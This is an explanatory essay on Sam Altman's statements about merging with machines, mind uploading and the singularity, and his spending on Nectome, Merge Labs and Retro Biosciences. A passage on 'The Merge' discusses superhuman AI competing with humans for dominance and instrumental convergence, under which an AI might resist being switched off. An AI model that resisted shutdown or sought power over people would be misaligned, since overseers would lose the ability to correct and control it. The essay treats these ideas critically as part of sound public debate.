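# Sam Altman on longer life, mind uploading and superintelligence, and his economic case for AI

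## Why do some people say that Altman's aims are religious?

Sam Altman (born 1985) is an American entrepreneur and the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that gives startups money and advice. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory whose mission, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), was to build general-purpose AI "that benefits all humanity".

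Altman's best-known essays argue for AI mainly on economic grounds: cheaper goods, faster science and shared wealth. But he has also said that he expects his brain to be uploaded, and he has put $180 million into a company that aims to lengthen healthy life. Some critics, several of them scholars of religion, conclude that older, quasi-religious aims underlie the economic case. In their view, AI does for people like Altman what a god, salvation or an afterlife does in a religion.

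Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. OpenAI defines it in terms of economically valuable work. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" and used it to mean a system that handles complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

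The singularity is the point or period at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes very fast. Altman describes it as gradual and dates it loosely. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon", the term for the boundary of a black hole. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he said the singularity had arrived. By December he had moved it back a little. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as placing humanity "on the eve of the singularity".

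Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, according to the Religion News Service article *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Mind uploading, which no one has done with a human, means copying the information in a brain into a computer so that the person, or a copy of them, runs there.

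### The record in outline

- October 2016: *The New Yorker* publishes a long profile in which Altman talks about a merger of humans and machines.
- December 2017: Altman publishes "The Merge", a blog post that calls such a merger probably our best case.
- March 2018: News breaks that he has paid a deposit to Nectome, a startup working on brain preservation.
- 2021: Altman gives $180 million to Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing. The public learns of it in 2023.
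- March 2021: He publishes "Moore's Law for Everything", on falling prices and the sharing of wealth.
- September 2024: He publishes "The Intelligence Age", on the prosperity that AI could bring.
- June 2025: He publishes "The Gentle Singularity", on a slow and manageable passage to superintelligence.

Altman made most of his striking statements about merging and uploading between 2016 and 2018, before ChatGPT gave OpenAI a mass-market product. He wrote his economic essays later. He may have changed his mind, or he may just have been addressing a different audience.

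### "Magic intelligence in the sky"

The phrase that critics like to quote comes from an interview about OpenAI's funding that Altman gave the Financial Times in November 2023. Today in the Markets' *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build 'superintelligence'* reproduces the article. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI earlier that year, but training costs kept OpenAI unprofitable, and Altman expected "to raise a lot more over time" from Microsoft and others. On 6 November, OpenAI had announced customised versions of ChatGPT and a GPT Store for them.

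Altman said OpenAI's "one single product" is "intelligence, magic intelligence in the sky", and added, "I think that's what we're about." He described what people saw when they looked at the company as channels into that product. These were a research lab, an API (the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models), the Microsoft partnership, ChatGPT and now a store.

The phrase is easy to read as religious, because it places a mind in the sky and calls it magic, and the last remark makes this mind the purpose of the company. A plainer reading is that "sky" refers to the cloud, the industry's long-standing term for computing delivered over the internet. OpenAI's models run in data centres, and customers reach them that way. "Intelligence in the sky" would then be a service, something like electricity from the grid, that people use through apps. "Magic" need not be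 religious either, because in the same interview Altman said of Nvidia's new competitors that "the magic of capitalism is doing its thing".

The setting favours the plain reading, because Altman was explaining to a business newspaper that a company with several apparent businesses had one thing to sell. But this is also an interpretation, since he did not mention the cloud and the published interview contains no follow-up question about what he meant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"* took the phrase as his name for AGI and the products as a means of reaching it. If that is right, he was describing something OpenAI hoped to build as well as something it already sold.

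### What Altman has said about God and religion

Altman was interested in religion as a model for companies before OpenAI existed. In a 2013 blog post, *Successful people*, he repeated a saying he had heard from Qi Lu, then an executive at Microsoft, which ranks founders of companies below founders of countries and ends with "The most successful people create religions." Altman agreed that the best founders are trying to make "something closer to a religion", and wrote that a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it. He was explaining why big companies seldom come from pivots, in which a startup switches from one idea to another, and he used "religion" to mean a mission that people hold on to.

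Y Combinator's founders also used religious language about startups. In *Five Founders*, an essay on the founders he most admired, Paul Graham wrote of meeting Altman that "the doctrine of the elect applies to startups", a reference to the Calvinist teaching that God has chosen in advance whom to save. So the 2013 post is poor evidence that Altman worships anything, though it does suggest that he understood early how a company benefits when its staff treat it as a cause.

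Aymeric Roucher, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, was in the audience when Altman spoke at a developer event in London in 2024. Roucher wrote that Altman said he did not pray for God to be on his side but prayed "to be on God's side", and that working on the models "definitely feels like being on the side of the angels". The Decoder published Roucher's account and cited it, along with the "magic intelligence" line, as an example of Altman's spiritual language.

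The first half adapts a saying long attributed to Abraham Lincoln. The second half sounds less mystical in its likely setting. According to 20VC's *Sam Altman* (2024), the podcast interviewed Altman on stage at an OpenAI developer day and released the recording on 4 November 2024. Recall's *What Startups Will be Steamrolled by OpenAI* (2024), a machine-made summary, reports that he was asked about morale after failed training runs. He replied that his team bets on deep learning and believes that this puts it on the right side of progress. If the remark about God belongs to that answer, as it probably does, it was a figure of speech for trusting a research method when training runs fail.

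Altman gave his fullest account of his beliefs in September 2025, when the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked him directly (The Singju Post, *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on Tucker Carlson Show*, 2025). He said that nothing about AI felt divine to him "or spiritual in any way". He called himself Jewish, with "a fairly traditional view of the world", though he does not read the Bible literally. He was "somewhat confused" about God, but he believed "there is something bigger going on than can be explained by physics". He had never really felt any communication from it.

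Later in the conversation Carlson argued that AI is a religion, because people assume that it is more powerful than they are and look to it for guidance. He complained that it lacks a catechism, a public statement of what it is for and against. Altman did not take offence, and pointed to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In November 2025 Carlson's network reposted part of the interview as *Sam Altman's Dystopian Vision to Replace God With AI* (2025), though nothing in Altman's answers about God supports that title.

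Altman's answers are somewhat weaker evidence of what he believes because he had reasons to sound conventional. He is a chief executive with hundreds of millions of users, and he was talking to a religious conservative. But he brought up a mystery beyond physics without being asked, and he kept it separate from AI, which counts against the view that AI has taken God's place in his mind.

Altman often speaks about AI in plainer terms than others in his industry. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church to worship an AI godhead. At OpenAI, the reported rituals centre on Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, who is said to have led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and burned an effigy of "unaligned" AI. AP News' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* (2025) collected statements from eight people. Altman's was that humans are ceasing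 to be "the smartest thing on planet Earth", which is a large claim but not a theological one. Critics sometimes add the religious language themselves. Joebot's *Faith Based Futurism*, a hostile commentary on "The Intelligence Age", uses the phrase "godlike AI" where Altman, in the sentence it quotes, wrote only "superintelligence".

### A substitute religion, a sales story or a forecast

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, offers a psychological explanation in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He argues that religions are patterns humans evolved to deal with the anxiety of living lives that are finite and largely beyond our control. In his view, people who leave religion keep that anxiety, along with what the psychologist Ernest Becker called the "denial of death", and those in the technology world recreate the old patterns in new forms.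 Because money and power alone do not ennoble a life, he suggests, some prefer "a story so big it makes religions of antiquity seem small".

Besides Levandowski's church, Epstein describes Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures those who failed to help create it, and a Mormon transhumanist who believes the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are the same thing. None of these examples is about Altman, so Epstein's explanation applies to him only if he resembles the people Epstein describes.

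Histories of the idea also leave open what Altman himself believes. Labowe-Stoll's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* opens with Altman's London remark and traces a wish to escape the body from the logician George Boole, who had a mystical experience at seventeen, to Marvin Minsky, who hoped to move people into machine bodies before they died. She says her thesis is about a genealogy, not any specific researcher. An essay in The Immanent Frame (2026), a forum on religion and secular life, calls the singularity "an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God", but that describes an idea in circulation, which Altman may or may not hold in that form. The philosopher Émile Torres ties Altman more directly to a family of transhumanist beliefs.

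The religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns draws on Altman's own writing. In *Beginning the intelligence age*, published in The Immanent Frame, she picks out his statement that society is "a form of advanced intelligence" and his thanks to parents and grandparents for the "scaffolding" they built. She reads this as a handover in which intelligence that belonged to everyone passes, after models have trained on it, to systems that companies own and rent out. She compares this with Francis Galton's hope, in 1904, that eugenics would take over the work of religion. She calls "secular religion" "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a hint about where to look. The resemblance between Altman's story and scripture doesn't show that he wants to live forever.

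David Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, looks instead at who gains from the story. In October 2024, in a passage that the blog ayjay reproduces, he called Altman's approach "textbook Silicon Valley mythmaking". In this myth, humankind is on the edge of a breakthrough, the hard problems are basically solved, and investors should "spend billions now" to "make trillions later". Karpf finds the same story in the dot-com boom, nanotechnology, cryptocurrency and robotics. He says the technologies disappoint, but the stories keep regulators and the public from getting involved while the builders grow rich.

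Altman's Financial Times interview fits Karpf's argument well, since Altman talked of a single grand product while seeking money for it. But AI has advanced a great deal since Karpf wrote, which weakens his comparison with cryptocurrency. It does less damage to his point about who benefits, because a forecast can be correct and still serve as a sales pitch.

The remaining possibility is that Altman means roughly what his essays say. "The Gentle Singularity" refers to an event horizon and "wonders", but it also gives the electricity use of an average ChatGPT query (0.34 watt-hours) and predicts that people in the 2030s will still swim in lakes. In April 2026, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman (2026) posted a list of his beliefs. It begins with prosperity for everyone, the empowerment of all people and the advance of science and technology, which he calls "moral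 obligations for me". The list reads like a creed, but its contents are worldly. The same post describes something like conversion, "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it", but the danger he draws from it is people's craving to control AGI. The weakness of this reading is that it treats Altman's public case for his company as a report of his motives.

The three readings lead to different expectations about what he says and what he pays for.

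| Reading | In his words | In his spending | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute religion (Epstein, some scholars of religion) | Death and transcendence recur for years, before any audience; faith outlasts missed dates | Large personal sums for his own survival, even at poor odds and with no return | He drops the subject, or pays only token amounts |
| Sales story (Karpf) | The boldest claims cluster around fundraising and change with the listener | Money goes where profit or publicity is | Costly bets that he kept quiet; statements that hurt OpenAI |
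| Secular forecast (Altman's essays at face value) | Mechanisms and rough dates, which he revises as events come in | Stakes in several technologies that he thinks are near, sized to their prospects | Claims that no event could change; personal hopes that the forecasts do not explain |

Altman's statements of December 2026 give limited early evidence on whether his aims are religious. Sanders reports that Altman wants limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human input, because he is not very confident that it would go well for people. As a "natural-born tech accelerationist", he found this conclusion hard to accept. Asking for limits fits a forecaster who has changed his mind better than a believer awaiting salvation from AI. Karpf could reply that rules on the most advanced research can also protect the leading companies.

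Altman's spending should be better evidence than his statements for deciding between these interpretations of his aims, provided that one looks at the terms. He might invest in a longevity company because he fears death, because he expects a profit, or because he thinks biology will advance quickly. It matters more how much of his own wealth he committed, whether he could expect it back, and whether he told anyone.

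## What does Altman mean by merging with machines?

"The merge" is Altman's name for humans and AI growing together, in forms that range from dependence on software to brain implants. He used the term in a 2016 interview with *The New Yorker* and in a 2017 essay, and it appears in the name of Merge Labs, a company he co-founded. In the interview he said he would love to upload his brain, but the essay never mentions uploading or escape from death. Merge Labs is working on a way to use a computer by thinking.

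### The argument of "The Merge"

Altman begins *The Merge*, a short piece he wrote at the invitation of the publishing site Medium, with a popular Silicon Valley question about when humans and machines will merge. He reported that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought people had stopped saying "singularity" partly because the word suggests a single moment, and he expected the merge to be gradual and therefore hard to notice.

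His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, superhuman AI will arrive, and so will genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces. Science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow.
2. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict.
3. Humans and superhuman AI would be two such species.
4. A single team, in which every member cares about the others, would avoid the conflict.
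5. A merge is therefore "probably our best-case scenario".

Altman leaves the third step unstated, though the conclusion depends on it.

He also argues that the merge has already begun, because phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He says no single person still understands the algorithms behind these services. People improve the AI, the AI changes people, and AI helps design the chips that later AI will run on. Altman calls this "co-evolution" and expected it to speed up, because computing power and the number of smart people working on AI were both growing exponentially.

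The essay's most quoted phrase is "biological bootloader", which Altman uses to describe an outcome to avoid. A bootloader is the small program that runs first when a computer starts. It loads the operating system, hands over control and has nothing more to do. Altman guessed that humans might play this part for digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", unless they worked out what a successful merge looks like.

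He ends by asking the whole world to take the matter more seriously, because worldwide coordination is slow and "we need it for this". He doesn't say what governments should agree on. But the request makes sense only if people still have a choice, so he must think that the arrival of these technologies is inevitable but the form of the merge is not.

### Does the argument hold?

Altman gives no reason why an AI would want dominance. Animals compete for position because evolution favoured those that did, but a machine gets its aims from training. His own account of existing algorithms suggests they are not our rivals, since he writes that they "optimize for what their creators tell them to optimize for", though in ways no human could work out. On that account, a harmful social media feed reflects a conflict between its users and the company that runs it.

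A better defence of this step, which Altman doesn't use, is the idea AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. They point out that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and easier still if nobody can switch the system off, so a capable AI might compete with people without wanting to rule them. This argument would support the prediction of conflict, but it would also make it important how engineers choose and check an AI's goals, and merging would be only one of several possible remedies.

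Joining a team also doesn't remove conflicts of interest, as divorces and boardroom fights show. In Altman's picture, the members avoid conflict because they care about one another. If a superhuman AI cared about people, they would be safe without electrodes, but if it didn't, electrodes would give it access to their brains. Alex Hudson raised part of this problem in a December 2017 blog post answering the essay, writing that Altman's merge assumes that "the machines will want to bring us with them".

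Some people favour merging for a different reason, which is to keep humans capable whether or not AI wants dominance. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which is sympathetic to Altman's idea, suggests that people may need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their collective grasp on the world. This argument seems sounder than Altman's, but it works only if the human half still contributes something the machine couldn't do as well alone.

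Hudson objected that using a phone or any other tool, or deferring to one, is not merging with it. If it were, crows would have started merging too, since they also use tools. Many adults trust a calculator with sums they couldn't do by hand, and nobody thinks they have merged with it. Hudson thought a better sign would be technical progress without human involvement, such as software that discovers new materials or finds better algorithms. AI has since done a good deal of this work, but machines that advance without people are, if anything, moving away from a merge.

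In a footnote, Altman calls "attention hacking" the sugar epidemic of his generation, and says that he is angry and unhappy more often than he used to be and can only wistfully remember having an attention span. If phones are an early stage of the merge, it looks little like a team whose members look after one another. Altman resisted the attention hacking with what he calls "a real effort", and a person can put a phone in a drawer, but an implant that sends signals into the brain would be harder to get away from. Its maker would also have access to much more than clicks.

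### Uploading, and the charge that Altman wants humanity replaced

Altman put the idea much more strongly in the *New Yorker* profile of October 2016. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him as saying that the merge had begun and was "our best scenario", and that any future without one would bring conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He called uploading brains into the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" and added, "I'd love that." He also said that people need to "level up", because their descendants will either conquer the galaxy or end consciousness in the universe for ever.

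In the April 2026 Truthdig article, the philosopher Émile Torres thinks Altman really means uploading. Torres starts from Altman's phrase "one team" and argues that because a superintelligence can't become a biological human, the two can form a single team only if humans become digital. In Torres's view, digital people would be a new species, so humanity would disappear whether the AI destroyed it or people became digital. Torres calls the view that posthumans should replace humanity "pro-extinctionism", and calls Altman a pro-extinctionist who is careful not to advertise it.

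The uploading remark is good evidence for part of this, because Altman volunteered it, spoke of "our brains" as well as his own, and later paid a deposit to Nectome. Torres also cites a second *New Yorker* article, from 2026, in which Altman said that winning, for him, would mean that people "crazy uplevel" and everybody gets to live in an "insane sci-fi future". Torres takes this to mean disembodied minds running on hardware, but it could as easily mean implants, gene therapy or very long lives.

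The essay fits Torres's reading badly, because both forms of merging that it names, electrodes in the brain and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", leave people with their bodies. Torres says little about the electrodes and dismisses the friendship as not a true merge. Yet in a July article for The Nation, *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) counted teenagers' AI companions as evidence that the merge is under way, and noted that they match Altman's description. If friendship with a chatbot counts as merging, people can merge without ceasing to be human.

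Torres also changes what Altman said about enslavement. Altman said that without a merge, humans could enslave AI or AI could enslave humans. The Truthdig article turns this into a forecast that AI and the merged will enslave everyone who declines to join them. Altman didn't predict that, and he said nothing about people who decline. This omission is a real fault in his position, since many people would refuse an implant, let alone an upload, and he has never explained what place they would have on the "one team".

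Whether uploading would amount to extinction depends on what you think is worth preserving. If everyone uploaded, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, and Torres would be right in the biological sense. Someone who believes that a person can survive a change of body would say that nobody had died. Altman's "I'd love that" suggests he believes this about himself, though one enthusiastic sentence to a journalist doesn't set out a theory of personal identity.

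Torres is more persuasive in The Nation on the difference between improving people and replacing them. Torres has no quarrel with stone tools, pacemakers and cochlear implants, which help humans to live as humans, but objects to technology that would end the human condition. Torres thinks dependence on AI prepares people to accept this, and reports that when a class of 350 students at Case Western Reserve University was asked whether they knew a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. For students like these, Torres writes, losing AI might feel like "a serious if reversible form of brain damage". This supports Altman's claim that the merge has started better than anything in Altman's essay does.

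By 1 May 2026 Altman was describing his aims differently, writing on X that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate" people and "not entities to replace them". According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he also called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term. He expected people to find new and more fulfilling work, and expected those who didn't want to work hard to still have an "amazing life of prosperity".

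Torres answered that the post was meant to calm people frightened by layoffs, and that it contradicted what Altman had said until very recently, including his remark that "entire classes of jobs will go away". Torres argued that replacement is exactly what will happen if the AI companies get their way. The two are partly discussing different things, since Altman's post was mostly about work. He could consistently hope that people keep their jobs and later upload their brains. He has not withdrawn the 2016 remark, and he mentions the merge again in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity".

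The position on human control seems to have changed. In 2016 Altman presented human control without a merge as one side enslaving the other. In a 2026 statement headed *Built for Broad Benefit*, OpenAI presented it as the safe arrangement, saying that powerful AI must remain "subject to human control" and that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The statement may not reflect Altman's own view, and it suits a company that needs the public's goodwill, as the sales-story reading would predict. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a merge is the only alternative to war.

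### Merge Labs

Merge Labs is developing a brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer. It announced its first large funding round on 15 January 2026. Bloomberg put the total at $252 million, and TechInformed gives the reported valuation as roughly $850 million. Elon Musk's Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, had raised $650 million in June 2025 at a reported value of about $9 billion. OpenAI wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that such interfaces would be a "natural, human-centered way" to use AI, and that it would work with Merge Labs on AI models for scientific research. It listed six co-founders, including the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, and Altman, who was taking part "in a personal capacity".

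OpenAI reportedly made the largest investment in the round (Built In, *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*), though the exact sum is unknown (The Decoder, *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*). Altman has a clear conflict of interest because he runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs and sits on its board (Business Today, 2026). His own financial interest is less clear. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that he would not be investing (cited in SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs*, 2026), but a founder can own shares without buying any.

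The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman in May about his outside holdings in general. It was concerned that he might be using OpenAI to "bolster the value" of companies in which he has a stake, and asked for a briefing from an OpenAI officer who oversees reviews of such conflicts. According to AllMind's *Sam Altman Defends Himself From Conflict Of Interest Claims At OpenAI Trial*, he said in his defence that he had "always been recused". Recusal keeps him out of the decision, but the colleagues who make it still know that he has a stake in the company.

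Merge Labs provides little evidence about Altman's motives. If he put in none of his own money, the investment shows what OpenAI and the other investors were willing to fund, and a new way to use ChatGPT is an ordinary commercial reason to invest. R&D World reported in October 2025 that Altman said he wanted to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond.

Most advanced brain interfaces use electrodes, which surgeons place in or near the brain to pick up electrical signals. Merge Labs wants to use ultrasound and molecules instead. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, which summarises a report in Nature, explains how ultrasound would read brain activity. When neurons in a region become very active, more blood flows there. Sound waves bounce off the moving blood cells, and a computer uses the echoes to estimate which regions are active. The sensors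 could sit just below the skull and cover a much wider area than electrodes do. But blood flow is a slow and indirect sign of thought, so the method can't read a person's intentions in real time, which is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to talk to ChatGPT by thinking.

Ultrasound can also send signals into the brain. Several beams that meet at one point change the pressure around the cells there and alter how often they fire. Sonogenetics would make this more precise. Rice (2025), in *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms*, describes it as delivering genes to chosen cells so that they respond to focused ultrasound. According to BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an industry database entry, Merge Labs plans to combine its imaging with engineered proteins that act as "molecular reporters". If such proteins responded to a neuron's own activity, the device might not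 have to wait for blood flow to change. These methods would require safe, lasting gene delivery to the brain, which healthy customers may be slower to accept than patients with few alternatives.

Merge Labs has published no human data and no timetable for clinical trials, and it says that it plans to "think in decades rather than years". One of its job advertisements describes a team that runs studies in living organisms for the rest of the company. In June 2026 another laboratory, Aleph, presented what it believes is the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain (*Ultrasound imaging of the brain*, 2026). The image was made through an intact skull and does not show neurons.

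All of this is very far from uploading. *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story by Ashlee Vance that shares Altman's title, describes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who can move a cursor with his mind. Controlling a cursor takes only a direction, a speed and a click, which a small sample of neurons can supply. Aleph estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. Its own method could in principle record a million separate points, but a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each point would combine the activity of some 86,000 cells.

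Even a perfect recording of every neuron's activity would not be a copy of the mind. Much of what a person knows is stored in the strength of the many trillions of connections between neurons, and most of that knowledge is not in use at any given moment. An upload would also have to work out what the brain would do in situations it had never met, which a record of its past activity doesn't show. For that, scientists would need the wiring itself and a good model of how each part behaves. At present they can trace the wiring in enough detail only in dead tissue that has been preserved and cut into extremely thin slices. If Altman has taken any practical step towards his own upload, it is therefore the deposit he paid to Nectome, not Merge Labs.

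## What has Altman paid for to delay or survive death?

Altman paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to Nectome, which is developing a way to preserve brains so that someone might one day read them. He also put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which is working on drugs and cell therapies for the diseases of ageing.

### The deposit to Nectome

In March 2018, MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"* revealed that Altman had paid a $10,000 deposit to join Nectome's waiting list. The deposit was fully refundable, and 25 people had joined, including Altman. The service was "not yet for sale" and might not be for several years, so Nectome was using the list to test demand. Y Combinator had accepted the company into its programme while Altman was president. He told the magazine he was pretty sure minds would be digitised in his lifetime,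 and said, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

Altman's $10,000 deposit only held a place in Nectome's queue, though people often say that he bought an upload. Nectome had nothing to deliver, and even a finished service would have covered only preservation. Uploading would still have depended on someone inventing it. The mistake began within days, when Fortune's *Brainstorm Health Daily* (2018) wrote that Nectome was offering to embalm brains "for $10,000" and called the depositors "paying customers".

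No report since the 2018 one seems to establish whether Altman kept his place on the list or asked for his money back. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* says he is on the list, but relies on the 2018 report.

He may also have had a business reason to join. Nectome was due to pitch to investors at Y Combinator's "demo days" the following week, and having Y Combinator's president on its list of would-be customers would have helped the pitch.

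### How the method works, and what is missing

The technique is called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Nectome's co-founder Robert McIntyre developed it with the cryobiologist Greg Fahy at an earlier company. It has four steps:

1. A team pumps fluid through the arteries to wash out the blood.
2. It pumps in a fixative, a chemical that binds proteins to one another and so locks the cells in place.
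3. It adds a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, to replace water that would otherwise form damaging ice crystals.
4. It cools the brain for storage, to roughly −32°C according to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026).

The second step makes the procedure fatal. Older cryonics companies such as Alcor, which keeps bodies and heads in liquid nitrogen, hope that future doctors will revive their clients. Nectome wants to preserve the information in the tissue, as a computer's disk keeps its files when the power is off, but doesn't expect the tissue to live again.

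To upload a preserved brain, scientists would first have to read its structure. A single nerve cell can connect to 8,000 others, and in 2018 imaging the connections in even a square millimetre of mouse brain was an overwhelming task. Researchers have since mapped about a cubic millimetre, but a human brain is more than a million times larger. Ken Hayworth is a neuroscientist who supports the idea, and his Brain Preservation Foundation gave McIntyre and Fahy an $80,000 prize for a preserved pig brain. He thought that reading a brain might be possible "in 100 years".

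Someone would then have to turn the map into a working simulation, and nobody knows how much detail that would need. The connections might be enough, or a memory might depend on molecules that the method doesn't preserve. Edward Boyden, an MIT neuroscientist who was working with Nectome, said only data could settle the question.

Even a perfect simulation might not be the same person. MIT Technology Review's 2018 article described the result as "someone a lot like you, though not exactly you", and McIntyre said that for him a simulation was "close enough that it's worth something". A copy of Altman could remember his life and speak as he does while Altman stayed dead. An engineer could also run two copies at once, and it is hard to see how both could be him.

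Altman's deposit is slightly at odds with his forecast, because he won't need to be embalmed if engineers learn to digitise minds while he is alive. The deposit makes most sense as cheap insurance in case the forecast is wrong.

### The objections in 2018

Nectome originally planned to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine and pump the chemicals into their neck arteries while they were alive and under general anaesthetic. The company believed that California's assisted-dying law would allow this. Hayworth said he would probably choose the method himself if he were terminally ill, but he worried that asking for deposits could look like enticing people to kill themselves. He thought McIntyre "may have already crossed" the line.

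The MIT Media Lab ended its subcontract with Nectome within weeks, after the magazine described how the company promoted its technology (Korosec, 2018, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*). About a third of a $960,000 federal grant to Nectome had been going to Boyden's laboratory.

Other scientists objected to the idea itself. Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, had already accused transhumanists of selling "abjectly false hope", and he called it "comically arrogant" to leave future generations with banks of brains to look after. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Time Traveling Refugees*, wrote that the company had "no clue" about the later steps. He described its customers as hoping to wake up in the cloud, or whatever people would call it by then, "heaven perhaps?" His title also suggests a practical problem, since the preserved, like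 refugees, would depend on strangers who had no obligation to take them in.

Brooks's joke about heaven resembles the charge that Altman's aims are quasi-religious. Like many religions, Nectome offers life after death to people who prepare for it. But a depositor needs much less faith than a religious believer, because he can think the odds are poor and still decide that the place is worth $10,000, especially if he can get the money back.

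### The 2026 pig study

Nectome was in the news again in 2026 for a preprint in which Aurelia Song, Anna LaVergne, Borys Wróbel and colleagues tested the method on pigs after their hearts had stopped. The team found that it had to start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes, and that cells were clearly damaged when it started closer to 18 minutes. According to a news report quoted in the blog post *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026), the reason is clotting, which after some minutes without a heartbeat stops fluid from flowing through the brain's small vessels and keeps the fixative from reaching the cells.

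Future Timeline (2026) reported that, within the time limit, electron microscopy showed intact membranes, mitochondria and synapses, and the researchers could follow nerve fibres through three-dimensional images. In the abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, they call the results "connectomically traceable whole brains", meaning that someone could in principle trace all the wiring. They judged this from samples, as nobody has traced an entire pig brain. They also project that the tissue will stay stable for thousands of years.

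The researchers did not recover a memory or any brain activity. Fixed cells cannot fire, so the study is evidence that structure survives, but it did not test whether a mind could run again. It also casts doubt on Nectome's first human trial. In February 2018 the company began preserving an elderly woman's brain 2.5 hours after her death, more than ten times the limit it has now found. McIntyre called the brain "one of the best-preserved ever".

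Nectome now wants to work with terminally ill people in Oregon, where the law allows them to take a lethal prescription. The team would begin embalming after the patient's heart has stopped, whereas in the 2018 plan the embalming itself would have killed the patient. The new plan is easier to defend legally and ethically, but the team has to be waiting nearby to start in time, so the procedure would be of little use to someone who died suddenly at home.

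The company also sells preservations in advance, and buyers can transfer them to someone else. In *Nectome all that I know*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person worried that a powerful figure facing a death in the family might take reckless risks with AI in search of a cure. Another replied that Altman's deposit suggested the opposite, since he might put money into preservation and become more patient. This is speculation, but the logic is sound, because someone who expects to be preserved and later revived has less reason to hurry superintelligence. There is no report that Altman has bought one of the new preservations.

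### How Altman came to fund Retro

Retro Biosciences launched publicly in April 2022 with $180 million from a source it didn't name. In March 2023, MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed that the whole sum had come from Altman. He had invested it in 2021, the same year he put $375 million into Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company. Retro received about a third of the combined sum, which he said was "all my liquid net worth" (Prakash, 2023, *The tech mogul who gave the world ChatGPT is investing $180 million*).

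Altman became interested in ageing around 2015 through "young blood" experiments. Scientists had sewn old and young mice together so that they shared a bloodstream, and the old mice seemed partly rejuvenated. In the magazine's account, partly reprinted in *Can Ageing be Prevented?* (2023), he said that a series of unexpected results made him think there might be a secret "easier to find than we think". In 2020 researchers in California got a similar effect by replacing some of the plasma of old mice with salt water and albumin, a blood protein. Perhaps the effect came from diluting something harmful in old blood, rather than from anything special in young blood.

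According to *Retro Biosciences* (Ye, 2026), an analysis for the investment firm Contrary, Altman then offered to fund work on plasma by Joe Betts-LaCroix, a part-time partner at Y Combinator. Betts-LaCroix was already planning a company with the chemist Sheng Ding to pursue two other approaches, and Altman suggested that he start one company to pursue all three.

Altman has stayed involved. Ye reports that he and Betts-LaCroix make up the board, and that they meet once a week so that Altman can hear the highlights and make suggestions. The board may be larger, because Fortune (2025) reported that the Italian financier Sandro Salsano had joined it. Betts-LaCroix, who told MIT Technology Review "I am the bureaucracy," makes the decisions.

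### Ten more healthy years

Retro aims to add ten years to the healthy human lifespan, the years a person lives without serious age-related disease. Press reports often shorten this to ten more years of life, which is a different goal. Ye puts the average worldwide gap between lifespan and healthy lifespan at 9.6 years in 2019. Retro could therefore come close to its target without anyone living longer, if it made the last decade of life healthy.

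In Freethink's *Retro Biosciences wants to add 10 healthy years to your life*, Betts-LaCroix said that when some people ask why he isn't helping humanity live to 1,000, he answers, "'Cause I don't know how." He doesn't expect a single cure for ageing, and hopes to have up to three drugs on the market in ten years.

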